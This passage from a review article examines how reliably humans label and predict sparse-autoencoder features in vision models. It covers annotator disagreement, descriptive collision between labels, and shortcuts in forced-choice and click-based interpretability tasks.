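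This would take a lot of work, even for a tenth of the features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants needed 25 minutes on average for two vision features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water, although they also had a second task. At that pace, one person would need nearly 140 hours for 660 features. The researchers also excluded participants whose descriptions of both features were missing or very unspecific. This is a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but a test of reliability should count vague descriptions, since they may mean the feature is hard to label.

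Two people can agree on a label that is too vague to be useful, such as "part of an object". A blind matching test would reveal this. A person who has never seen the features would read one label and choose which of five displays it describes. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The other four displays should come from features in the same layer and category, because it is too easy to distinguish a feature for green patches from one for dogs. For "L-shaped corner", suitable alternatives would be features for curves, crossings and T-junctions. The displays should again use images that the labeller did not see, so that the matcher can't rely on details specific to the original images.

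Decoy labels would measure how readily people accept a wrong label. Raters would judge whether a label fits a display, with some of the labels taken from other features. If they accepted 85% of the real labels but also 60% of the decoys, most of their approval would have little to do with the label being right. Decoys from unrelated features would be too easy to reject. A harder decoy would be "round fruits" for the feature that fires only for Granny Smith apples, because a rater would have to notice that every fruit in the display is the same kind of apple.

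## Why do careful annotators give the same feature different labels?

Anyone who repeated the Yonsei labelling would assign some different labels, even if they made no mistakes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* calls sorting features "inherently subjective" and accepts that its labelling will have missed some subtle concepts. Missing a concept is an error, but two annotators who interpret a feature differently may both be right. Knowing where a disagreement came from helps to tell these cases apart.

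### What the display shows or hides

Two people can read the same heatmap differently. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues studied this early on in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), using a bird species classifier. They trained a small extra network to compress 4,096 of the classifier's units into five features per species, then made heatmaps showing where each feature responded in each photograph. Five annotators grouped the heatmaps for 12 species and named each group, leaving out any heatmaps they could not interpret.

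The five annotators largely agreed on which heatmaps to name, but agreed less on what to call them. Most heatmaps received a name from everyone or from nobody, and the unnamed ones often highlighted the edge of the picture or part of the background. One person's "Eye" group overlapped with groups that another called "Head", "Eye" and "Head and Wing". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues suggest that some people named only the brightest spot, while others included dimmer areas.

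Neither reading is a mistake, because a heatmap doesn't show where the response stops mattering. MILANNOTATIONS avoided the problem by highlighting only the regions in the top 1% of a unit's activations. That makes annotators more likely to agree but hides the weaker responses.

Annotators can also disagree because some rely on the cropped patches and others on the whole images. For the animal-forehead feature, the first group might write "short fur" and the second "animal faces".

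### Fur, dog or animal

Many differences between labels are about how specific to be. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched different annotators' groups of heatmaps by the heatmaps they shared, then compared the groups' names. On average, the names were equivalent for 57% of the heatmaps in matched groups. The figure rose to 98% when they also accepted names where one covered part of the other, such as "Wing" and "Open Wing". This second rule is generous, since it also accepts "Wing" and "Wing and Eye", which differ about a picture where only the eye is visible. Agreement also varied by species. Names were equivalent for 98% of heatmaps of the red-winged blackbird but only 30% for the green-tailed towhee.

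People vary in the same way when they name ordinary objects. *Object Naming in Language and Vision* (Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda, 2020) collected about 36 names for each of 25,000 objects in photographs. For one object, 53% of people wrote "cake", 19% "food" and 6% "dessert". Psychologists call "cake" the basic-level name, the moderately specific one that people usually prefer. "Food" is more general, while "dessert" classifies the cake by its place in a meal. Generality was not the most common way that names differed in the dataset, so asking annotators to be more specific would not remove all the variation.

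A dog can correctly be called both a dog and an animal, but a feature's label is also a prediction about new images. Suppose all nine of a feature's top images show dogs. "Fur", "dog" and "animal" all fit, but "fur" predicts that the feature will fire on a fur coat, "dog" that it will fire on a hairless dog, and "animal" that it will fire on a lizard. Choosing between the labels requires testing the feature on those images.

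Some visual patterns are also hard to put into words at any level. The Yonsei researchers found that a few top patches often conveyed a pattern more clearly than a short description could. Two annotators may therefore see the same pattern and still write different labels.

### Where one category ends and another begins

Written definitions reduce disagreement only if they don't overlap. Almost any object is also a concept, so the animal-forehead feature fits both "object" and "semantic" in the Yonsei scheme, which has no published rule for choosing between them. Two annotators who choose different labels may therefore have the same beliefs about the feature.

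The choice between "miscellaneous" and "polysemantic" depends on what the annotator notices. For example, the top patches of the feature for the narrow space between two objects might show a strip of sky between buildings, the gap between two chair legs and some wall between two people. An annotator who notices the gaps could choose "miscellaneous", because the patches share something that no other category covers. One who doesn't would see sky, furniture and people, and might choose "polysemantic". The second annotator would be wrong, but no written definition would have helped.

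The Yonsei researchers identified position detectors by calculation instead of judgement. They measured the mutual information between a patch's position and whether the feature fired there, meaning how much knowing one reduces your uncertainty about the other. They counted a feature as a position detector if the mutual information was above 0.05. Other reasonable cut-offs gave similar results, because position detectors were clearly separate from other features. Calculating whether a feature is "semantic" would be much harder.

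### How consistent a pattern must be

Annotators also need to decide how many exceptions a label can have. If 16 of a feature's 20 top patches show graffiti and four show shop signs, one annotator might write "graffiti" and ignore the signs, while a stricter one might call the feature polysemantic.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, found a difference of this kind among three interpretability researchers judging SAE features from the language model Gemma-2-9b. The experts used a program that showed them 20 passages on which a feature fired, along with descriptions written by three AI models. They sorted features into five categories:

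| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Well-explained | The descriptions capture what the passages share |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions leave out a pattern in the wording, such as a common prefix |
| Missed context | The descriptions leave out a shared topic, field or tone |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no coherent pattern |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily, as when one fires on words starting with "sta" except "state", and the other fires only on "state" |

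Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones. Of the 233 features given a final category by hand, only 33 received one from more than one expert, so few judgements could be compared directly.

The experts' results also differed in the two "missed" categories. One expert's session ended with 70 features under missed syntax and 731 under missed context, while another's ended with 1,187 and 243. Most of this gap came from a classifier that extended each expert's labels to all 16,384 features. Each expert had placed only three to six features under missed syntax and two or three under missed context by hand, so a few borderline decisions could have had a large effect.

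Raters need a threshold even to decide whether a familiar word fits a picture. *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) studied 10,668 image-label pairs, with labels such as "bird" or "chef". It identifies three sources of ambiguity: the image and label themselves, the rater's background, and how the task is set up. For 38.5% of the pairs, neither "yes" nor "no" received at least 66% of the votes. Just over half of the "bird" pairs were ambiguous. Raters were divided or unsure about paintings of birds, a team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary photographs, because contestants had chosen pairs that machines were likely to get wrong.

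The wording of the question also affected the result. One group of raters judged whether the label applied to the image, and a second group saw a machine's answer and judged whether it was correct. The outcome changed for 35.8% of the 8,326 pairs that both groups judged. Only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no, and the other changed pairs moved into or out of the ambiguous range. Wording may not explain every change, because the groups were made up of different people and pairs near the 66% line could have crossed it by chance. Still, someone asked "What does this feature detect?" may apply a different standard from someone asked "Is 'graffiti' right?"

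### What the annotator knows

Annotators can label only what they recognise. Someone who doesn't know the variety would probably label the feature that fires specifically for Granny Smith apples "green apple", which wrongly predicts that it will fire on other green apples. A person who has studied perspective drawing would be quicker to spot a feature for vanishing points.

Background can influence even simple judgements. Parrish and colleagues recruited raters in the United States, Canada and India. For one drawing, 67% of the American raters accepted the label "bird", 60% of the Canadians rejected it, and all the Indian raters were unsure. This is an extreme example, with no more than 14 raters from any country. Across all the image-label pairs, country explained about 1% of the variation in answers, compared with 6% for the label and 8% for the type of task. The 1% figure is probably too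 low, because the researchers first removed differences between individual raters, and each rater belonged to only one country.

Experts can miss patterns too. One expert in Kim and colleagues' study remarked that surface patterns in text were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. The same could happen with images. Even an annotator who knows a great deal about dogs may see nine of them and write "dog" before considering that the feature might respond to the texture of the fur.

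### Anchoring on a suggested answer

People who see a possible answer first tend to judge the evidence in relation to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Two of the three experts in the language-model study formed their own idea from the passages before reading the AI models' descriptions. The third first read a summary of the descriptions, which for feature 10361 was "missing". This expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and decided the descriptions needed revision. Later, the expert looked again, noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to well-explained. The same expert reversed two other verdicts in this way.

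Kim and colleagues attribute all three reversals to anchoring. That is plausible, but three verdicts from one person are weak evidence. For feature 10361, the suggestion also turned out to be right, and the problem was that the expert initially interpreted it too narrowly.

Larger experiments on other tasks provide better evidence. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Each figure had one correct answer in the table. Feature labels are harder to check, so annotators may be at least as likely to accept wrong ones.

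Anchoring can also make annotators agree more. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of five people tagged quotations with help from GPT-4's suggestions. The tags chosen by at least three of the five overlapped with the suggestions by 81% to 87%, at least 40% more than for people who had no suggestions. All five agreed significantly more often when the suggested tags were already filled in. Beck and colleagues point out that high agreement can make labels look better than they are when every annotator has seen the same suggestion.

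Liu and colleagues reported high agreement for language-model features, but both raters were judging the same finished descriptions. If each rater had written a description instead, the two might have been quite different.

The class names in the Yonsei display could have the same effect. If most of a feature's top images carry the name of one dog breed, two annotators who use that name as their label will agree, even if the feature responds to a collar.

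### When one label covers many features

Short labels can also hide differences between features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed labels that experts had written by hand for 722 SAE features from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. There were only 235 distinct labels, with an average length of three words, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features.

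All 101 labels could be true. According to the annotators' notes, one of these features fires in algebra, another in scientific writing and another in several languages. "Plural nouns" describes each of them but doesn't tell them apart. McCann calls this descriptive collision and measures it using mutual information:

$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Here F is a feature picked at random from N features, A is its label, and n_a is the number of features with the label a. The first term is the number of bits, or well-chosen yes-or-no questions, needed to identify one feature among N. The second is the average number of bits still needed after reading the label. For example, identifying one of eight features takes 3 bits. The label provides all 3 if each feature has its own, but only 2 if each label covers two features, which leaves 1 bit still needed.

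The maximum for 722 features is 9.50 bits, and the labels provided 6.65, or 70%. Missing 2.85 bits is equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely features after reading the label. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of those bits (101/722 × log₂ 101), about a third of the loss.

Labels would probably collide less often in a random sample of features, because many of these 722 features concern grammatical number, as other common labels such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs" show. The calculation also leaves out the layer a feature comes from, which a reader would normally know and could use to narrow the choice.

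These numbers come from language models, so the 70% should not be applied to vision, but the same arithmetic applies. Identifying one of the 200 features that the Yonsei team annotated in a layer takes 7.64 bits. Eleven categories can provide at most 3.46 bits, which leaves the equivalent of 18 features to choose from. Free-text labels can narrow the choice further, but different features can still share a label. The team's explanation of how the model recognises a Granny Smith apple uses "green colour" for features in layers 0 to 5. In the much older scene classifier, six units shared the label "lamp" even though each responded to a different type of lamp.

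Different visual features may be especially likely to get the same label when they differ in ways that people can see but rarely name, such as the exact angle of a curve. The Yonsei researchers found that different curve features respond to different angles, but a dozen of them might all be labelled "curve". For some of these features, they provided small drawings of the pattern, which can distinguish angles that a short label would not.

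Avoiding collisions can also reduce agreement. Two annotators who write "curve" for every curve feature will agree perfectly, but their labels won't distinguish the features. If one writes "upper half of a circle" and the other writes "arch, open at the bottom" for the same feature, their labels are more informative but no longer match word for word. Rewarding exact agreement in a study therefore encourages vague labels.

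McCann proposes testing whether a label can distinguish a feature from the features most similar to it. A judge would see one input that activates only the labelled feature and another that activates only a similar feature, then use the label to decide which is which. A label that fitted both equally well would score about 50%, no better than guessing. McCann also proposes a less demanding alternative, dividing a label's score by the number of features that share it. This would be easy to game, because adding a different meaningless word to each copy of "plural nouns" would remove the penalty without adding any information.

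### Telling errors from equally true labels

In *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming*, Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues (2020) tried to separate mistakes from real variation in the names people gave to the 25,000 photographed objects. They discarded names that only one person had used for an object, then had three new people judge whether each remaining name was suitable and whether it referred to the same object as the most common name.

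In a photograph of a polar bear with a ball, "bear", "polar bear" and "animal" passed the check. "Ball" failed because it named the wrong object, and "dog" failed because it misidentified the right one. About 7% of individual answers named the wrong object and 4% misidentified the right one. Removing the names that failed lowered the average number of names per object from about three to 2.2. Much of the variation was therefore among acceptable names.

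This method would be riskier for features. If four annotators call a feature meaningless and a fifth correctly labels it "vanishing point", discarding one-off answers would delete the only correct label. The checkers could also look at the object itself, whereas feature annotators can see only how a feature behaves on particular images, not what it responds to in general. Even for text, *VariErr NLI* (2024) stated that the field lacked both a theory and a sound procedure for separating errors from plausible variation.

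One workable way to assess conflicting labels for a feature is to compare the activations they predict. "Beak" and "nose" predict the same activations on photographs of birds, so both are acceptable. "Fur" and "dog" make different predictions about a fur coat, so a picture of a fur coat can show that at least one of the labels is wrong. If no image could settle a disagreement, the annotators disagree about wording or categories rather than about the feature.

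The best remedy depends on the cause:

| Cause of disagreement | What it usually means | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Display | An error, if the display hid the pattern | Show patches and whole images, and mark the same region for everyone |
| Level of description | Several labels fit the top examples | Keep all the labels until new images separate them |
| Overlapping categories | Both answers may be correct | Write definitions that say which category takes priority, or allow two |
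| Tolerance for exceptions | Annotators have different standards | Set a threshold, and record confidence and the number of exceptions |
| Knowledge | Often an error, because someone missed a concept | Use expert raters with different backgrounds |
| Anchoring | An error that several people may share | Record each person's own label before showing suggestions |

Recording annotators' confidence would preserve information that short labels lose. In the collection McCann studied, 70 features had an additional note, and 39 of those notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". But confidence should not be used to decide who is right, because people can be confident in a wrong description.

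Kim and colleagues recommend sending borderline features to additional experts and recording the decisions in a shared codebook, with example features for each category. They also found that three experts combined scored 0.62, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 individually, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the five categories equally.

That improvement is weak evidence that voting helps. The test covered only features that at least one expert had labelled by hand, so the combined group had a hand-made label for every feature, while each individual's results used the classifier's guesses for features that person had not labelled. Replacing those guesses with hand-made labels produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, and majority voting added nine. The reference answers were also one researcher's judgements, made after consulting an AI model's reasons, so anchoring may have affected them too.

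Voting can correct an occasional mistake, but it works poorly when all the labels are true. If three people write "wing" and two write "open wing", a vote would keep the vaguer label, even if the feature never fires on a folded wing.

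## Can people predict how a feature will respond to new images?

Someone who understands a feature should be able to predict whether, or where, it will fire on an unfamiliar photograph. Running the photograph through the network shows whether the prediction was right. The interpretability ratings in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* had no such check.

Researchers can also score predictions without deciding whether two people's labels match. But a correct prediction does not guarantee a correct label, because people can match a new image to the examples by eye without being able to say what the images have in common.

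### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that most later studies copied. The researchers tested InceptionV1, the classifier in which Olah and colleagues had found curve neurons. They treated each learned filter as a unit and defined its activation as its average response over the whole image.

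Participants saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and, on the other side of the screen, nine that activated it least. Two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, appeared between the two sets. Participants chose the photograph they thought would activate the unit strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

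The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% of the time with synthetic images, and close to chance without references. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The researchers had included photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better. A second experiment with 23 people had the same outcome, and people with experience of neural networks did no better than those without. These results support the Yonsei team's decision to leave synthetic images out of its display.

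The scores are close to an upper limit, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes. Someone who has grasped only part of a unit's pattern can still tell its most-activating image from its least-activating one. Participants also seemed to rely on more than the pattern. Three of them stressed that the least-activating images were important to their decisions, and the researchers were often surprised that participants had found the correct image.

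### Nine models and an automatic judge

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the task to test whether larger and newer models are easier to understand. Over 1,900 crowd workers gave more than 130,000 responses, covering 767 units in nine models, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, workers answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. The newest designs, including a vision transformer, scored slightly below InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old.

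These scores depended heavily on the use of extreme photographs. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the task with slightly less extreme photographs, such as those at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Units that were easy in the original task were not always easy in this one. People had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme images, but this did not amount to understanding how it behaves in general.

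Human judges are also expensive. The researchers estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the judges with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. They calculated the probability of choosing the correct photograph as:

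$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,]\big)$$

Here q⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ the one that activates it weakly. E⁺ and E⁻ are the two sets of reference images, and s is the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and α controls how quickly the probability changes. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

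This score's correlation with the human results was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across single units. The human scores for single units are noisy, so even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to pick the easiest and hardest units in two models, and new participants did much better on the easy ones. They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54.

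The automatic judge's success suggests that the task doesn't require much understanding. DreamSim compares pictures without describing the unit, yet its comparisons predict which units people will find easy. Like DreamSim, people may have been matching pictures by general resemblance, without working out what the unit responded to.

### Right answers without understanding

Participants can use the least-activating images to choose an answer without knowing what the unit detects. If those images all show corn, and so does one of the two photographs in the middle, a participant can reject that photograph and choose the other.

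In 2026, Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry little or no information about the unit. If the task measured only understanding, people should have scored 50%. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches, 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials. Both scores were significantly above chance.

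The shortcut is therefore worth more for one model than the other, which makes their original scores misleading to compare:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 had the higher accuracy in 2023, but subtracting the baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead. Colin and colleagues emphasise this reversal, but it depends on how the correction is done. ResNet-50 could score at most 40 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 could score 46.4 above its own. The last row estimates the share of trials that people understood, assuming they relied on the shortcut for the rest, and on this estimate the two models are practically tied. Each baseline is also uncertain by about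 two points either way. ResNet-50's original three-point lead is therefore poor evidence that it is easier to understand, but the correction doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier.

The automatic score has the same weakness. If the images in E⁺ are equally similar to both photographs, their two terms cancel, leaving s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻). This difference is positive whenever the weakly activating photograph looks more like the weakly activating references than the other one does. A unit could therefore score above 0.5 because of the corn alone.

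### Are features easier to predict than neurons?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) had already noticed the shortcut while comparing features with neurons in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 people for three experiments on ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older convolutional network. They extracted features using non-negative matrix factorisation. Like an SAE, this method rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of learned directions, but it allows no negative numbers.

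The researchers paired each neuron with one feature. To find it, they took the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most, broke down the layer's activity on them into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. On average, the features influenced the model's output at least as much as their paired neurons did, so the features' advantage did not come from choosing clear but unimportant patterns.

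In the second and third experiments, the researchers tried to remove the shortcut by matching the categories of the reference images. If the strongly activating images showed dogs, for example, they looked for weakly activating images that also showed dogs, or at least related animals.

| Experiment | Accuracy for features | Accuracy for neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 83.5% | 78.8% |
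| ResNet-50, matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% |

People were more accurate with features than with neurons in all three experiments, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. In the two experiments with matched categories, accuracy for features rose with depth (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38), while accuracy for neurons showed no reliable trend. ResNet-50 was significantly easier than VGG16 when people judged features, but not when they judged neurons.

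The researchers looked through the matched trials and concluded that the matching had only partly removed the shortcut. The shortcut was available for both features and neurons, so it probably does not explain the whole difference between them, but it may have changed the size of that difference.

It is less clear that the result applies to SAE features. In an exploratory test of vision models, Zimmermann and colleagues used their automatic score to compare a layer's original units with features from two kinds of SAE, and found no systematic difference. That score includes the shortcut, so it may have hidden a real advantage. But the 2024 experiments gave features favourable conditions, because the researchers fitted each one to the top images of a single neuron, whereas an SAE has to divide up the activity of a whole layer.

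### Pointing at a feature and describing it

For their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong option. In both, participants first see a synthetic image, nine top photographs and their heatmaps. The first task measures *localizability*: participants see a new photograph and click where they think the feature is most pronounced. The second measures *semanticity*: participants describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Participants can do well on one task and poorly on the other. For example, they might easily find the narrow space between two objects but struggle to describe it.

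The researchers tested six vision transformers. Two are supervised models, the small ViT-S and the Base-size ViT-B. The other four are foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from images paired with text. All four foundation models are Base size, so ViT-B is the appropriate comparison.

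To choose comparable features, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad classes of object. For each model, they found the three features that contributed most to classifying each photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features. A pilot had shown that testing many features gave a more stable average for a model than testing a few features repeatedly. The design suits comparisons between models, but most features received too few clicks for a reliable individual score.

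In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026), Colin, Oliver and Serre tested about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks. Of them, 228 did the clicking task, about 40 for each model. The rest described features, about 300 from each model.

### How a click becomes a score

Scoring a click requires knowing where the feature is in the new photograph. The researchers estimated this with RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image many times and records how the activation changes. Regions that raise the activation when visible get high values in the resulting heatmap.

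Some heatmaps have one small bright spot, while others are bright over half the image, so a click's raw value would mean different things for different features. The researchers therefore convert it. Let p be the share of pixels with values no higher than the clicked one, and let p_μ be the corresponding share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\,\dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

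Suppose the mean is at the 70th percentile. A click at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.83. A click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25, and a click on the brightest pixel scores 1.

The score of 0.5 that Colin and colleagues call the chance level is actually the score for clicking on a pixel of average brightness. Random clicks in this example would score 0.40 on average, because 70% of the pixels are below the mean. But people don't click at random. Most photographs have a main object, and the features that help classify a photograph will often be on it, so someone who ignored the examples and always clicked on the main object might score well above 0.5. For this task, the researchers did not repeat their control with uninformative examples, so the size of this second shortcut is unknown. It could also differ between models, which was their criticism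 of the older task.

The heatmaps are another source of uncertainty. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) points out that attention mixes information from across the image, so the patches where a feature fires are often not the ones that cause it to fire. For example, a CLIP feature for roaring faces depends on the eyes and nose as well as an open mouth. A participant who understood the feature could reasonably click on any of these parts, but the heatmap might highlight only one of them.

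The click task also tests only part of what people could predict from a label. Participants click where the feature is most pronounced, so they don't have to decide whether it is present. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, someone who thinks the feature means "fur" and someone who thinks it means "dog" would probably click in the same place. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* used a more demanding task, in which participants saw five examples and then predicted low, medium or high activation for each of 16 regions in ten photographs, half of them chosen at random. But the experiment began with only 21 participants and covered two features.

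### The supervised model comes out ahead

The 2026 study reports these median scores for understanding, along with average confidence:

| Model | Clicks (out of 100) | Plausibility of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
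| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Its lead on clicks depends partly on the method used to make the heatmaps. Rescoring the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method left ViT-B first but cut its lead over the best foundation model from 6.3 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The evidence that ViT-B is easier to understand is therefore much stronger when it is compared with DINOv2 and SigLIP than with DINOv3 and CLIP.

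The researchers used CLIP to score how plausible the descriptions were. Descriptions paired with the wrong features scored about 0.19, so the models' scores of 0.253 to 0.274 were better than chance but close together. CLIP scores better distinguish precise descriptions from vague ones when the descriptions are compared with crops instead of full photographs. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored the same on full photographs, but on crops "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29 and "stingray" scored 0.261.

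CLIP scored the descriptions and was also one of the models being evaluated, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other image-text models. ViT-B still ranked above every foundation model and SigLIP still ranked last, but CLIP dropped to third among the foundation models with one of the new scoring models. All seven scoring models were trained on images paired with text, so they may share a bias towards things that captions usually mention. They also compared descriptions only with top images, whereas *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a way to test labels on other images too.

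The choice of features may have favoured the supervised models. The researchers selected features that help sort photographs into ImageNet classes, and supervised training teaches a model to recognise named classes. A feature that helps identify stingrays is likely to be easy to find and name. The foundation models might have equally clear features that matter more for other tasks, such as judging depth.

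The low scores for DINOv2 are a reason to be more cautious about the Yonsei team's labels for that model. But Colin and colleagues took features from only the end of each network, so their results give no evidence about the middle layers, which the Yonsei annotators found hardest.

### When confidence misleads

DINOv2 had the most confident descriptions but the least agreement, and it also came last on clicks and second to last on plausibility. The differences in confidence are small, which is itself a problem, because average confidence was almost the same for DINOv2 (3.68) and ViT-B (3.61) even though ViT-B scored 15 points higher on clicks. Confidence also correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

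People's confidence sometimes matches their accuracy. Borowski and colleagues found that people were both more confident and more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images. Confidence may therefore help show which display works better, even if it doesn't show which model's features people really understand.

An interpretability rating is like a confidence rating, since both record whether a person feels that a pattern is clear. A person could therefore rate a DINOv2 feature highly for a pattern that seems obvious but is wrong. Researchers could test this by having the same people rate features and then predict where those features fire. They could check whether the predictions are more accurate for features rated "yes" than for those rated "maybe".

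### Are localised features easier to understand?

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that might explain the differences between models. The strongest candidate was locality, the degree to which a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image. They measured it from the heatmaps with this formula:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

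Here x lists the heatmap's n pixel values, ‖x‖₁ is their sum, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 1 if a single pixel has all the activation and 0 if every pixel has the same amount. For a heatmap of four pixels with values 1, 1, 0 and 0, H is about 0.59.

Across the six models, average locality correlated with click scores (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). The researchers suggest that people can see what to look for when a feature is confined to one object part or texture, but have to guess what the highlighted regions share when it is diffuse. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored nearly nine points higher on clicks than DINOv2.

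The explanation is plausible, but each correlation is based on only six models. With so few models, many properties will appear to matter. For example, the published figures imply a correlation of about −0.94 between plausibility and the share of a model's activity that its SAE reconstructs. Taken at face value, this would mean that worse SAEs produce features that are easier to describe. That might be true if a poor SAE captures mainly the obvious patterns, but six models are too few to separate this explanation from locality.

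Another candidate the researchers found is how well similarity in a model matches human judgements at a coarse level, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset, this match correlated at 0.84 to 0.85 with all three measures of understanding. The researchers acknowledge that locality and coarse similarity may vary together across the models.

Some of the link with locality may also come from how the study measured it. The same method produced the heatmaps used to calculate locality, score clicks and choose the crops for plausibility. Agreement, the only one of the three scores calculated without heatmaps, had the weakest correlation with locality, barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.048).

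Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar link across individual units in their 2023 data but found no reliable relationship between how localised a unit's activations were and how accurately people predicted its response. Their participants compared whole photographs, so locating the pattern mattered less, and the units were neurons instead of SAE features, so both results can be right. Comparing many features within a single model would test locality better because the model's training would be constant.

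Having only six models also weakens the conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance, because a correlation across six models must be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant. Click scores correlated at −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, and plausibility correlated at −0.77 with performance at dividing images into labelled regions. Neither correlation is significant, but the first is close to the −0.54 that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models with their automatic score. More capable models may well have features that are somewhat harder to understand.

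## Does a label describe the feature beyond its strongest examples?

Most of the prediction experiments used photographs from the extremes of a feature's range, and people did much worse when Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme ones. Hand-written labels may also be less reliable beyond the strongest examples, because annotators usually write them from the top examples alone. Those examples leave out images that activate the feature weakly and images that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

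### A label that fits every top image

Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs includes 1,000 of dogs, and a feature fires on 200 photographs in all. The 20 that activate it most strongly show poodles, water spaniels and other curly-haired dogs, so the annotator writes "dog", which fits all 20.

The feature labelled "dog" responds to curly fur. It fires strongly on 120 images of curly-haired dogs and weakly on 80 images of sheep and woolly rugs, but not on the other 880 dog images. The label therefore leaves out 40% of the images where the feature fires, and 88% of the dog images don't activate the feature.

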